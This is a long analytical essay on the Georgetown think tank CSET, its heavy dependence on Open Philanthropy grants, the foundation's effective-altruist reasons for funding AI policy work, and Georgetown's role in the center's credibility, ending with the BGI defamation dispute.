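# CSET's national-security identity and its effective-altruist funding

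## CSET, its founding funder and the question of identity

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank in Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service in Washington, D.C. Its researchers study how new technologies, especially artificial intelligence, affect national and international security, and write mainly for people in government. CSET opened in January 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the effective altruism movement. The foundation's staff worried that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. CSET then became known as a national-security organization, which raises the question of whether its people think differently from the foundation that launched it or only talk differently.

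About 30 people worked at CSET by July 2019. A few years later, when Open Philanthropy enlarged its grant, CSET counted more than 50 full-time staff and more than 120 reports. The staff has stayed near that size. CSET's *Helen Toner Wants to Be the People's Voice* excerpts a Fast Company interview in which the center's director spoke of a 50-person team. Reference works still give the center's total funding as about $57 million, which is years out of date. The enlarged grant added $42 million, and CSET then put its total funds for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million.

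CSET (2026) describes seven teams in its annual report for 2025. Six cover military uses of AI, cybersecurity, biotechnology, AI governance, the technical workforce and China's efforts to acquire foreign technology, while a data team builds tools for the others and for the public. For one project that year, researchers went through nearly 3,000 AI-related defense contract awards to see who was selling to the Chinese military, and found newer vendors alongside the traditional state-owned contractors. The Wall Street Journal ran the findings as an exclusive, and John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, gave the keynote at a conference that CSET based partly on them. Staff also testify before Congress and brief agencies. CSET's *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead*, a job notice of September 2026, lists duties that include briefing policymakers, speaking in public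 and meeting current and prospective funders.

CSET's first director was Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Dewey Murdick succeeded him. Helen Toner, who helped found the center and had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, became interim executive director on September 2, 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*. She still held the interim title when she testified to the Senate in April 2026, but by August her CSET staff page, *Helen Toner*, listed her as Executive Director.

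### What a think tank lives on

A think tank does research to influence policy but has no power to decide it. It depends on officials and legislators choosing to read its work, which they do largely because they have to take positions on far more subjects than they have time to study.

Toner described this at length in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that draws on effective altruism and takes money from the same foundation. The interview, *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), came out when CSET was about six months old. Toner said that when a technical subject like AI arrives, people in government struggle to learn it quickly and to tell good analysis from oversimplified cliché. She expected most of CSET's value to come from having the time to work out specific options that a busy official could use, rather than from brilliant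 new ideas.

Immigration was her example. Many people in Washington could say that the United States should attract more AI researchers, but a CSET fellow was studying particular visas and application procedures to find changes that agencies could make without a vote in Congress, since any immigration bill tends to become a fight over the whole system. CSET planned for most projects to run for several months and end in a long report with a shorter companion, such as an op-ed. A new report also gives its writers an excuse to ask for a meeting. The staff also answered narrower questions from individual offices at short notice.

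If officials can't easily check an analysis, they have to judge whether the analysts understand the subject and whether someone is paying them to reach a particular answer. A weapons manufacturer's paper on the need for more weapons may be correct, but a sensible reader will still trust it less. Philanthropic funding removes the commercial motive but not all of the suspicion, because a philanthropist who spends tens of millions of dollars on a research center presumably has strong opinions.

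CSET's rules show that its managers take the problem seriously. Under its *Funding Policy*, CSET bases its research agenda on policymakers' questions and its staff's sense of where analysis would help. The center does not lobby, though its researchers may assess which actions would promote security. Employees must disclose outside interests that overlap with their work, and managers keep a register of them. In its culture statement, CSET describes its approach as "independent of government, funder or ideological perspectives." These promises don't establish whether the center kept them, but they do show what its leaders think their readers care about.

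The difficulty is visible on the same page as the funding rules. CSET thanks dozens of donors there, among them Google.org, the Musk Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation, but only Open Philanthropy appears in the band above $10 million. (Neither its old name nor its new one is on the list of donors for 2025 alone. That list covers gifts made in a single year, so it says little about who paid for the center over its lifetime.)

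### The foundation and its ideas

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence of how much good they do per dollar, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. The partnership became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), but most of its money still came from the couple. Its communications director wrote in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) that for most of its history the organization had worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures."

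Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. In announcing the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion and now wanted to direct other donors' money as well. It had directed more than $100 million from such donors in 2024 and over twice that in 2025 by the time of the announcement. Another reason for the change was that journalists had come to meetings believing Open Philanthropy was part of the AI company OpenAI. Open Philanthropy is still the correct name for everything before that date, including the grants to CSET.

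Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good, and it counts risks from AI among its main causes. The foundation's new name did not change its tie to the movement. In a post on the movement's online forum, *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, a staff member answered "Nope" to the question of whether anything had changed, and added that the foundation would keep funding groups that help the community grow.

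AI is only one of the causes Open Philanthropy funds. Its staff compare causes by how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money it already attracts, and how much additional funding could achieve. This method has led them to fund work on malaria, lead poisoning and the treatment of farm animals. Open Philanthropy noted on its grant page for CSET that, even with this unusually large grant, it was still giving less each year to AI risk than to global health or to scientific research.

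Three further ideas explain why AI was on the list at all.

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Extinction would kill everyone now alive and prevent all later generations from existing, so longtermists think that making it even slightly less likely is worth great effort. Effective altruists need not accept longtermism or focus on existential risk, and many work on present-day poverty. People who aren't longtermists can also fear a catastrophe from AI, if only because they want to live through the next thirty years.

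Transformative AI is Open Philanthropy's term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen recall that in 2016 the foundation saw at least a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2036, an estimate that felt very bold to them at the time. They worry most that people might use AI to design biological weapons or entrench authoritarian rule, that humans might lose control of advanced AI agents, and that military and information systems might change so fast that governments accidentally escalate a crisis.

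### Two sets of questions in 2019

In June 2019 Toner testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress had set up to monitor risks in America's dealings with China. The commissioners wanted to know how worried to be and whether to restrict or withdraw from certain arrangements. She thought their questions were well informed, but she told Wiblin and Harris that parts of the government tended to think of AI like a rocket or an aircraft, as something a country could build and keep inside its borders. Elsewhere in the security establishment, officials were deciding whether to fund a technology, regulate it or buy it for the military. Competition with China came up so often in CSET's conversations with them that it became the center's first large subject. This is one participant's account, and she had a new organization to promote, so it is better evidence of what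 CSET was hearing than of what Washington as a whole believed.

Open Philanthropy was funding advice to people in national security and foreign policy, whom it described as "often overly focused on technological superiority." Such superiority does nothing to prevent accidents, which the foundation counted among the most important risks from advanced AI. It also included what it called emergent effects, such as an arms race or a first strike by a state afraid of losing its weapons if it waits. It believed that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make these risks much worse.

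The time horizons did not match either. An official with a procurement decision due this year has little use for a forecast that something has a 10% chance of happening by 2036. Robert Wiblin asked Toner in an interview whether anyone in Washington or at CSET thought about machine learning systems that could reason generally and apply what they had learned to new areas, as people do. Toner replied that she did not consider it in her day job, though it was interesting to read about on weekends. She said that Washington had "a healthy skepticism" of the idea, and that the subject was not really within CSET's focus because CSET wanted to be useful for near-term decisions.

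Still, the national-security and effective-altruist worlds had more in common than this exchange suggests. Arms races and accidental wars are among the oldest subjects in security studies. When Wiblin asked for a model of what CSET might achieve, Toner named the RAND Corporation's early Cold War work on nuclear deterrence, an attempt to keep a new technology from causing a catastrophe. In one of its first recommendations, CSET advised the federal agency that writes technical standards to build a national test bed for AI and develop standards for the safety and reliability of AI systems. A general who needs equipment to work and a philanthropist who fears losing control of machines could both support that recommendation, though for different reasons.

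### Strategic and substantive distance

The grant was public from the launch. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* named the Open Philanthropy Project as the funder, and Muehlhauser (2019) announced the foundation's support the same day in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. A center can be open about who funds it and still be at some distance from the donor, and that distance can have two sources.

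An organization keeps strategic distance when it separates itself from its funder's language and image because doing so helps advance aims they share. Suppose the director of an imaginary center shares its funder's belief that AI systems may one day escape human control. The director commissions a report on testing the software that drones use to recognize targets, and keeps any mention of extinction out of it. The director hopes that the testing offices the report leads to will eventually catch failures far more dangerous than a misidentified target.

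A center has substantive distance from its funder when it actually differs from the funder in what it studies, believes or recommends. Suppose instead that the imaginary center's analysts spend a year on drones and conclude that the danger their funder fears is too remote to plan for. They spend the next year's budget finding out why the air force takes so long to buy software. They would do this even if every official in Washington shared the funder's fears, because they don't think the danger justifies the money.

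A single choice can reflect both motives. The drone report might be the work of a director who sees it as a first step toward controlling much more powerful systems and an analyst who simply thinks that unreliable software gets people killed. One person can also hold both reasons and may not be sure which one motivated them. Outsiders can read the report but can't see the reasons behind it.

One way to distinguish strategic from substantive distance is to ask what would happen if Washington stopped being skeptical of the funder's worries. Strategic distance should shrink, since the reason for it would be gone, while substantive distance should stay the same. The test is less clear in practice, because whatever persuades officials may also persuade the analysts. In the summer of 2025 CSET held a closed-door workshop on AI systems that automate AI research, a subject much closer to the foundation's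 concerns than the visa procedures of 2019, but by then both the technology and Washington's views had changed.

Toner's answer about her weekend reading is hard to classify for much the same reason. A center that avoided the subject because Washington was skeptical of it would be keeping a strategic distance. But Toner also called the skepticism healthy, which sounds like agreement, and her point about near-term decisions was a judgment about what work was worth doing.

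## The grants, their terms and the funder's reasons

Much of the funding is public, although outsiders can't see the motives behind an answer like Toner's. Open Philanthropy published the amounts of four grants to CSET and, for the first, also its reasons and doubts.

### The sums

The founding grant, made in January 2019, was $55 million over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Georgetown was the formal recipient of this and the later grants. Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021, without stating a term, and $38.92 million over three years that August. Both were general support, which CSET could spend on its whole program. The fourth grant, made under Open Philanthropy's biosecurity program, was $3.33 million over three years for a study of dual-use research, meaning biology that could help both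 doctors and weapon makers.

Among the other donors, the Hewlett Foundation has the clearest record of its grants. The foundation's *Georgetown University* lists $2 million in November 2019 for CyberAI, CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. The foundation renewed that grant with $3 million in March 2022 and gave a smaller sum to the center as a whole in October 2024. Its other grants to Georgetown support work on climate policy and on alternatives to neoliberal economics.

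| Date | Donor | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $55,000,000 | 5 years | Launch of CSET |
| November 2019 | Hewlett Foundation | $2,000,000 | 24 months | CyberAI |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $8,000,000 | Not stated | General support |
| August 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $38,920,000 | 3 years | General support |
| After the August 2021 grant | Open Philanthropy | $3,330,000 | 3 years | Dual-use research in biology |
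| March 2022 | Hewlett Foundation | $3,000,000 | 36 months | CyberAI |
| October 2024 | Hewlett Foundation | $275,000 | 12 months | CSET as a whole |

The four Open Philanthropy grants add up to $105.25 million. Other totals are in circulation, most of which differ because they leave out some of the grants. CSET announced an increase of $42 million, though no single grant was for that amount. It was probably counting both the August 2021 grant and the biosecurity grant, which together come to $42.25 million. Adding $42 million to the founding grant of $55 million gives $97 million, which omits the $8 million grant of January 2021. CSET's phrase "more than $100 million" is accurate for Open Philanthropy's grants alone, whether or not CSET meant to include other donors. The outdated figure of $57 million is probably the founding grant plus Hewlett's first $2 million.

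The same $8 million probably explains why people counted the rounds differently. The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, called the $42 million the third round of funding, but in the same article Murdick, by then the director, called it the second.

CSET said the enlarged grant would fund it through 2025, but the stated terms end earlier. Five years from January 2019 end in early 2024, and three years from August 2021 end that summer. Either the center expected to spend more slowly than the stated terms implied, or the agreement with the university set a different schedule. Spread evenly over 2019 to 2025, the four grants come to about $15 million a year, compared with $11 million a year under the first grant alone.

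Open Philanthropy's share of CSET's income is possible to estimate, because CSET (2023) sorted its donors into bands in its fifth-anniversary report. Open Philanthropy stood alone above $100 million. The next band ran from $1 million to $6 million and held the Musk Foundation, the NobleReach Foundation and Hewlett, whose total CSET had put at $5 million. If every other donor gave the least that its band allows, they gave about $9 million between them and Open Philanthropy supplied 92% of the money. If they all gave the most, they gave about $21 million and its share was 83%. (This treats the bands as totals since the founding, which they must be if one of them starts at $100 million.)

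Either figure is high for a think tank. At an event recorded in the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025), a speaker reported that most think tanks worldwide get 30% or less of their money from any single donor, and that about a fifth get 80% or more from one donor.

Readers could not make the same estimate from the next year's list. The top band in CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) begins at $10 million, so Open Philanthropy's entry would look the same if it had given a tenth as much. The foundation's website still showed the exact sums, but a reader who relied on CSET's list would have badly underestimated CSET's dependence on the foundation.

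Murdick wrote in the 2023 report that CSET would diversify its funding, and it did gain new donors. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) names two who gave at least $1 million that year, Google.org and an individual, Craig Falls. CSET's *Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology Awarded $2M Google.org Funding* describes a project that uses language models to organize scientific data. The Smith Richardson Foundation, Hewlett, NobleReach and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. If Google.org's $2 million all counts toward 2025, that year's gifts came to at least $3.4 million. The top giving band has no upper limit, so the total may be much higher. The list doesn't show how much of the older money CSET had left to spend, or whether Coefficient Giving had promised more.

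### The case for the first grant

On its 2019 grant page, Open Philanthropy said it expected growing demand for government action if AI research kept progressing. Governments would then make large funding decisions or write regulations, and the effects would depend on details that nobody could yet foresee. The foundation did not know which policies would be right, but it thought officials would choose better if they had good advisers by then.

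It then complained that those officials focused too much on technological superiority, a criticism it took from *Technology Roulette*, a report that Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Superiority is not the same as security. If an air force has the world's best autonomous aircraft and one of them attacks the wrong target, its technological lead does not protect it from the consequences.

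An investigator might trace accidents of that kind to a faulty part. Danzig used the term "emergent effects" for effects that appear in a whole system but not in any single component. His example was the First World War, which he saw as a result of how states had adapted to new technology. In a familiar version, each general staff drew up railway timetables so that its army could mobilize before its neighbor's. Each timetable was a sensible precaution, but together they left diplomats very little time to stop a war. Something similar could happen if two nuclear powers each bought software to speed up their response to an attack. Each would see its own purchase as defensive, but a false alarm would leave both countries' leaders with minutes to think.

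This argument bears on how far apart CSET and its funder were, because Danzig, a former Navy Secretary, had already put the foundation's worry about accidents and arms races in the language of defense planning. CSET did not have to translate it. Danzig was not entirely independent, though. Open Philanthropy had paid for outreach about *Technology Roulette*, and its records show grants to the Center for a New American Security for his work in 2017 and 2018. He also appears among CSET's smaller donors. *Technology Roulette* is good evidence that someone of standing in the security establishment held the view, but weak evidence that many others did.

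Open Philanthropy's last reason for funding CSET was the team. It had spoken off the record to leaders in defense, intelligence and policymaking, and concluded that they respected Matheny. It also believed that Matheny was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology and broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. It described the wider founding team as likely to give "safety-conscious" advice.

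None of this appears in CSET's own goals, which the foundation listed on the same page. CSET would assess technology in countries of interest to US policymakers, write reports and briefings with practical options, and prepare staff and students for policy jobs. Any security think tank could have adopted the list. CSET's staff reviewed the page before the foundation published it, so they knew from the beginning that their funder's reasons were less conventional than these goals.

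### The foundation's doubts

Open Philanthropy described the grant as an excellent bet within its "hits-based" approach, under which it accepts many failures to get a few very large successes. It also listed several ways the bet might fail. People understood the risks and benefits of advanced AI so poorly that it might be too early to give useful advice, and new organizations run into problems that nobody predicts.

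Open Philanthropy also feared that heavy government involvement in AI, especially regulation, could come too early and do harm, and that CSET might bring it on by drawing attention to the links between AI and security. It funded CSET anyway because it thought CSET shared its caution and would communicate carefully.

Early on, CSET rarely talked about catastrophe and did not call for sweeping rules. Open Philanthropy had said publicly that it wanted care on this subject, so CSET's restraint in 2019 was what its funder hoped for. CSET's silence about regulation is therefore poor evidence of distance of either kind.

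The foundation also worried about losing Matheny, and wrote that if the director left it would "need to reconsider our support for, and alignment with, the future plans" of the center. It still named Matheny as CSET's leader when it made the $8 million grant in January 2021. Matheny left for the White House in March, and in August the foundation made its largest renewal, of $38.92 million.

So the foundation was willing to support CSET without Matheny, but little more can be concluded. The Open Philanthropy page for the August grant is four sentences long and mentions neither Matheny nor any reconsideration. The foundation may have reconsidered and been satisfied, since Murdick had belonged to the founding team it assessed in 2019, and by 2021 it had more than two years of CSET's work to judge. Or the two sides may have settled most of the renewal before Matheny left. Murdick told The Hoya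 that the first grant "was basically a risk" and that the new one was a validation of the center's work, which suggests that the foundation had moved from backing Matheny to backing the organization. But CSET had just received the money, so Murdick had good reason to describe it that way.

The renewal also does not show how much freedom the foundation was willing to allow. The grant would have looked the same whether the foundation renewed it because Murdick's plans stayed close to its own wishes or because it trusted the center to choose its own direction. The word "alignment" in the 2019 reservation is more informative, because it means that Open Philanthropy intended to consider where a CSET without Matheny was heading as well as whether its leader was competent.

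### Paying people who don't share the worry

Late in 2020 Open Philanthropy explained its wider policy in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. It opens with the collapse of the Soviet Union, which left more than 27,000 nuclear weapons in a disintegrating state. Two American foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, funded a task force on the danger, and Ash Carter and others wrote a report for it. Carnegie's president arranged for them to present the findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The senators introduced a bill, which Carter helped draft, to pay for dismantling the weapons. By 2013 the resulting program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

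Open Philanthropy added that it did not think risks from AI were like loose warheads. Still, it chose this story as an inspiration for its own grants. In that story, philanthropists who feared a catastrophe paid security experts to write a security study, and politicians acted on it. Open Philanthropy used a similar method with CSET.

The foundation's policy was to fund work that might improve the outcome of transformative AI, whether or not the people doing the work had any interest in transformative AI. It did so because it thought few people working on AI governance shared its focus, and requiring them to share it would have left few people to fund. It considered this lack of interest understandable, since the subject was speculative and lay beyond most organizations' planning horizons.

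Open Philanthropy also had a substantive reason, which it illustrated with nuclear command. Even a small set of AI systems with narrow abilities could do damage on the scale of the Industrial Revolution if the United States and Russia used them to automate parts of their nuclear command and control, and the systems became the main cause of an unintended war. Open Philanthropy called this only one scenario and hoped it was very unlikely. But if it is possible at all, an analyst who makes missile-warning software a little more reliable is reducing the risk the foundation cares about, even if the analyst doesn't know the term "transformative AI."

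In the policy, the foundation gives CSET as an example of better training and advice for governments, especially on issues "such as great power technology competition." Competition with China, the subject that did most to make CSET look like an ordinary security think tank, was therefore one the funder considered worth funding. The foundation estimated that more than 90% of its 2019 grant to the center went to AI governance.

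CSET's analysts could therefore disagree with the foundation without departing from its plan. Even if all of them had thought transformative AI was a fantasy, the 2020 policy would have allowed for that, provided their work on warning systems or Chinese procurement still looked useful to the foundation's staff. The disagreement would have been a problem for the foundation only if it led the analysts to drop such work or to recommend things the foundation thought dangerous.

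### Sign uncertainty

Open Philanthropy could have paid people to campaign for policies that would bring about any outcome it wanted from AI. It hesitated mainly because of what it called sign uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether reaching a goal would do good or harm.

The foundation said it did not know whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risks or increase them by shifting development to countries with lower safety standards. It also did not know whether faster AI progress would help, by growing economies and making politics less of a struggle over fixed resources, or hurt, by leaving too little time to develop and test safeguards.

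Its numerical example shows how much such doubts cost. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some benefit. The expected value is

(0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units,

or one unit for every $25,000. Now take a second grant with the same 40% chance of success, but with a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm and only a 40% chance of achieving nothing. Its expected value is

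(0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units,

or one unit for every $50,000. The second grant is twice as likely to do great good as great harm, and it is still worth only half as much as the first. If the chance of harm rose to 40%, it would be worth nothing. This is why Open Philanthropy could tolerate many grants that achieved nothing but had to be much more careful about grants that might backfire.

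Advice avoids some of this problem because the adviser can find out more before anyone acts. The foundation did not put numbers on this part of the argument, but an example in its own units can illustrate it. If a regulation is equally likely to produce 100 units of benefit or 100 units of harm, a campaign that gets it passed has an expected value of zero. Now suppose the government passes the regulation only if an adviser recommends it, and the adviser judges correctly 70% of the time whether it would help. There is a 35% chance that the regulation is good and the adviser supports it, and a 15% chance that it is bad and the adviser supports it by mistake. Otherwise it does not pass, so the expected value is 35 − 15 = 20 units.

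There is a gain only if the adviser is willing to advise against the regulation. An adviser who would recommend it whatever the evidence is worth nothing, like the campaign. So a funder that takes seriously its uncertainty about whether a policy would do good or harm has a selfish reason to want an independent center, apart from how independence looks to officials in Washington.

I would be too generous to the argument to stop there.

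Governments don't follow advice so neatly, and an adviser can also do harm by drawing officials' attention to a technology too early or by helping them race more effectively. Open Philanthropy conceded that it was somewhat unsure whether even the governance work it most admired would do more good than harm. Its policy goals already included more work on high assurance, meaning strong grounds for confidence that an AI system will behave as intended, and it had paid for both research and advocacy on the subject. CSET was therefore recommending something its funder already wanted when it advised the government to build a test bed for AI.

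### What a dominant donor can do

General support gives a think tank a good deal of freedom. The speaker at the Quincy Institute event argued that how funders give money affects a think tank's autonomy more than who the funders are, and that short-term project funding often limits independent research. According to CSET, Murdick similarly said that its funding let researchers pursue the most important topics "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables."

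The comparison with Hewlett bears this out. Nearly all of Hewlett's money was for CyberAI, and the Hewlett Foundation listed the areas that the project would cover, among them the risk of accidents in cyber operations. The donor with perhaps 4% of the total was more specific about its research than the donor with more than 80%. (Hewlett's list is also a reminder that one could pay for work on AI accidents without being an effective altruist.)

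Open Philanthropy was a large enough donor to influence CSET even if it never chose a research topic. It decided which founders to back, and founders hire the first staff and set the habits of a new organization. It also agreed with them on a mission, which was stated in the grant agreement. Tessa Baker, CSET's director of operations, told The Hoya that the foundation's trust in CSET to pursue that mission was "pretty fundamental" to expanding the grant. The foundation could also add a subject by paying for it separately, as it did with dual-use biology.

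Open Philanthropy's greatest power over CSET was the choice to renew or end its funding. If it had left and nobody had replaced it, CSET would have lost at least four-fifths of its income, whereas losing Hewlett would have meant trimming one project. A director who expects to ask for another $40 million in two years has reason to think about what the foundation will want to see, even if nobody there has ever requested a change. Such influence leaves no record, so the lack of any known instruction from Open Philanthropy is only modest evidence that CSET was free of the foundation's influence.

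Two things weakened the foundation's leverage over CSET. The first grant ran for five years, so CSET could displease the foundation during that time with little risk to its funding. The foundation also had no obvious substitute for CSET, which it described in 2019 as the best chance it expected to see for some time to fill an important gap. If it had withdrawn, it would have given up the largest policy center it had helped to build.

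CSET's published protections mostly guard against analysts having a private stake in a finding. Under its funding policy, CSET accepts money only from donors who respect its intellectual independence, and Georgetown's rules on financial conflicts of interest apply to the center. An employee whose outside interests conflict with a project may have to withdraw from it. The policy does not limit how much of the budget may come from one donor. It also does not address whether a donor may see drafts or what happens if a donor objects to a conclusion.

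## What Georgetown's school of foreign service supplied

Open Philanthropy gave its first grant to Georgetown instead of using it to start a free-standing nonprofit, and Toner explained why in her interview with Wiblin and Harris. She counted the university among three things that got CSET started, along with Washington's demand for information about AI and Matheny's willingness to lead. Georgetown had "really great cachet in DC" for work on security, she said, as well as experts on many sides of the subject and connections to decision-makers. The dean of the School of Foreign Service, Joel Hellman, was also eager to make the center work.

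Matheny gave similar reasons in Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, an interview for the launch. Many of the university's alumni worked in policy, and its Security Studies program had some of the country's leading thinkers on the subject. CSET would have its offices beside Georgetown's law school, next to the Capitol, so that its analysts could easily meet legislators. A new director will naturally praise the host, but Matheny also said that some other universities concentrate so hard on a technology that they miss its consequences. According to Georgetown's launch announcement, the university won the center over several other top-25 universities. The founders chose a school with strong ties to government over the places best known for building AI.

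### The launch in February 2019

Georgetown announced the center on February 28, 2019. The announcement opens with the center's size and its $55 million in funding. It names the donor, the Open Philanthropy Project, only once, in the third paragraph, at the start of a sentence about nonpartisan advice. The interview with Matheny does not mention the donor.

The interview does partly reflect Open Philanthropy's fears, since one of CSET's first three lines of research would examine how competing nations could avoid technological accidents and strategic miscalculation. But when the interviewer asked about press coverage of AI, Matheny said that current systems would not lead to Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films. They were more likely to lead to "digital Flubber," after the bouncing goo in a Disney comedy. He meant that the systems were fragile, and that anyone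 with an undergraduate's knowledge of computer science could fool most of them. This was a fair description of AI in 2019, and it would also have reassured any official who wondered whether the new center was worried about killer robots.

Journalists differed in how prominently they named the donor. The Washington Post's *Georgetown launches think tank on security and emerging technology* (2019) attributed the grant to "a private funding group" in its second paragraph and named Open Philanthropy and its main backers, Moskovitz and Tuna, near the end. Friedman's *Georgetown Announces AI-Focused Center* (2019), in an education-technology magazine, named the foundation in its first sentence. Neither article mentioned effective altruism.

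CSET posted an extract from The Washington Post's story on its website. The extract includes the phrase "private funding group" but ends before the group is named. The omission is weak evidence of concealment, because the extract comes from the top of the story and links to the rest. The foundation was open about its role too, and Muehlhauser's launch-day post linked to its published reasons for funding CSET and its doubts about doing so.

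The source of CSET's money was therefore public from the first day, but the reason for the funding took more effort to find. A congressional aide who read the Post would have learned that a Facebook co-founder's money was funding a new Georgetown center, but would have had no particular reason to connect it with fears of a catastrophe from AI.

It is hard to tell whether anyone planned this. Universities often name buildings after donors who give $55 million, so one passing mention looks modest. But a foundation has less use for such publicity than a wealthy alumnus does, and a university announcing a new center usually talks mostly about itself. CSET later wrote about its enlarged grant in much the same way, in a press release whose first sentence names Georgetown and the School of Foreign Service and refers to the foundation as "its main funder."

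### How the university lends its standing

Open Philanthropy makes a grant to Georgetown, and the university employs the researchers, who publish their work under the school's name. The web page for CSET's *Outpaced*, an August 2026 report on how the government clears software for military use, describes the center as "a policy research organization within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service." An official who opens the report sees the university's name immediately but has to search for the donors' names.

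Suppose a Senate aide receives two equally good reports on computer chips, one from Georgetown and the other from an institute that opened last spring with a single donor the aide has never heard of. Before relying on the institute's report, a careful aide would want to know what the donor wants in return and whether anyone outside the donor's circle thinks the analysts are any good. The aide might also wonder whether the institute will still be there next year to answer questions. Few aides would ask all this about Georgetown, because they know the university and some of them probably studied there.

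Yet the aide's questions also apply to CSET. Its money also came overwhelmingly from one donor, and in 2019 it had no more of a track record than the institute. Georgetown's name made people less likely to ask those questions, which helps a new center whether or not it has good answers. The institute would have needed to publish reliable work for several years and find other donors to earn the same trust, but CSET's founders wanted to advise people who were making decisions about AI that year.

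Wiblin asked Toner whether CSET's prestigious affiliations had made it easier to raise money and recruit, and she thought they had. She said being at Georgetown gave the center "the stability and the credibility" that made people willing to take a chance on it, even though it was still a little unsettled. According to the Post's launch story, CSET would start with about 15 people and grow to 35. It was most of the way to 35 by July.

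Georgetown was only part of CSET's appeal to recruits, who also knew that it had five years of funding. Many would have wanted to work for Matheny anywhere. He was already well regarded in defense and intelligence, so a free-standing center under him would not have been completely unknown. Georgetown probably helped most with people who had never met him and had only the name on the report to go by.

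The imaginary institute would have struggled most to match Georgetown's supply of students. Toner described research and training as CSET's two main goals. She said very few people both understood machine learning and could talk to an undersecretary of defense about that official's daily concerns. Matheny planned to hire graduate students with training in law, policy, computing or foreign languages, and undergraduates to analyze data and review the literature. More than 70 student assistants had worked on CSET's reports by the time The Hoya covered the enlarged grant.

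Georgetown has degree programs for people who already want to work in foreign policy, which gives CSET an advantage over an institute that simply hires interns. Students who spend a year at CSET take its way of thinking about AI into their next jobs. A former assistant who joins the State Department may call CSET for advice ten years later. This route into government depends on the government hiring people, and Georgetown students lost both jobs and internships because of the federal hiring freeze of early 2025, according to The Hoya's *Year in Review*.

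The school also gained from the arrangement. Hellman told The Hoya that it was "really critical" for a leading school of international affairs to have the kind of capacity CSET brought. CSET relied on money from outside the university, so Georgetown acquired a large research center without having to fund it. That gives the university a reason to keep the donor happy, which makes it an imperfect guard against the donor's influence.

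### What the university cannot supply

Georgetown can give its researchers academic freedom and enforce rules on conflicts of interest. But passing through the university does not make Open Philanthropy's money neutral, because the foundation still decided whether to renew the grants.

Georgetown also has its own donors and critics. The Hoya's *Groves Testifies Before House Committee* reports that in July 2025 Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, questioned the university's interim president, Robert Groves, about its funding from Qatar. Groves promised to be open about every dollar of foreign money. According to The Hoya's *GU Leaders Condemn House Report on Campus Antisemitism*, House Republicans have also accused the university of fostering antisemitism, partly through its centers for Middle East studies, and Georgetown disputes the accusation. Neither dispute is about CSET,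 but the center wants a hearing from both parties and carries the name of a university that some Republicans distrust.

### The BGI dispute

Georgetown's interests mattered more directly when a Chinese company threatened one of CSET's authors. Anna Puglisi had been the US government's national counterintelligence officer for East Asia before she became a senior fellow at CSET. In May 2024, shortly after she left, CSET published her report on BGI, a Chinese genetics company that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. Puglisi summarized the report's findings in *Testimony before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party* (2024). Most shareholders in BGI and a related company, MGI, had direct or indirect ties to the Communist Party. State investment funds held stakes in both companies, and some of the companies' leaders had held positions connected to the state.

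BGI's lawyers wrote to Puglisi on June 17, accusing her of defamation and asking her and CSET to retract the report. MGI's lawyers sent a letter in July demanding changes.

Puglisi went public at the committee's hearing on September 19, testifying that Georgetown had so far refused to indemnify her, meaning to cover the cost of her defense, and had not given her the support it had promised. Representative Jake Auchincloss, a Democrat, asked her why CSET wasn't defending her. She said she did not understand it and had not heard from anyone there (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *How the CCP Uses the Law to Silence Critics*, 2024). Representative Ro Khanna, also a Democrat, was surprised that Georgetown wasn't paying and offered to contact the university. The Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, praised her courage.

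Murdick, who was then running CSET, replied on LinkedIn. National Review's *Ex-Georgetown Researcher Claims School Has Withheld Support amid Chinese Biotech Firm's Threats* (2024) quotes him as writing that CSET and Georgetown "stand fully behind the report" and would defend it and its authors if the companies sued. He said they had told Puglisi so, and that she had chosen to hire her own lawyer and declined the university's legal help, which remained available.

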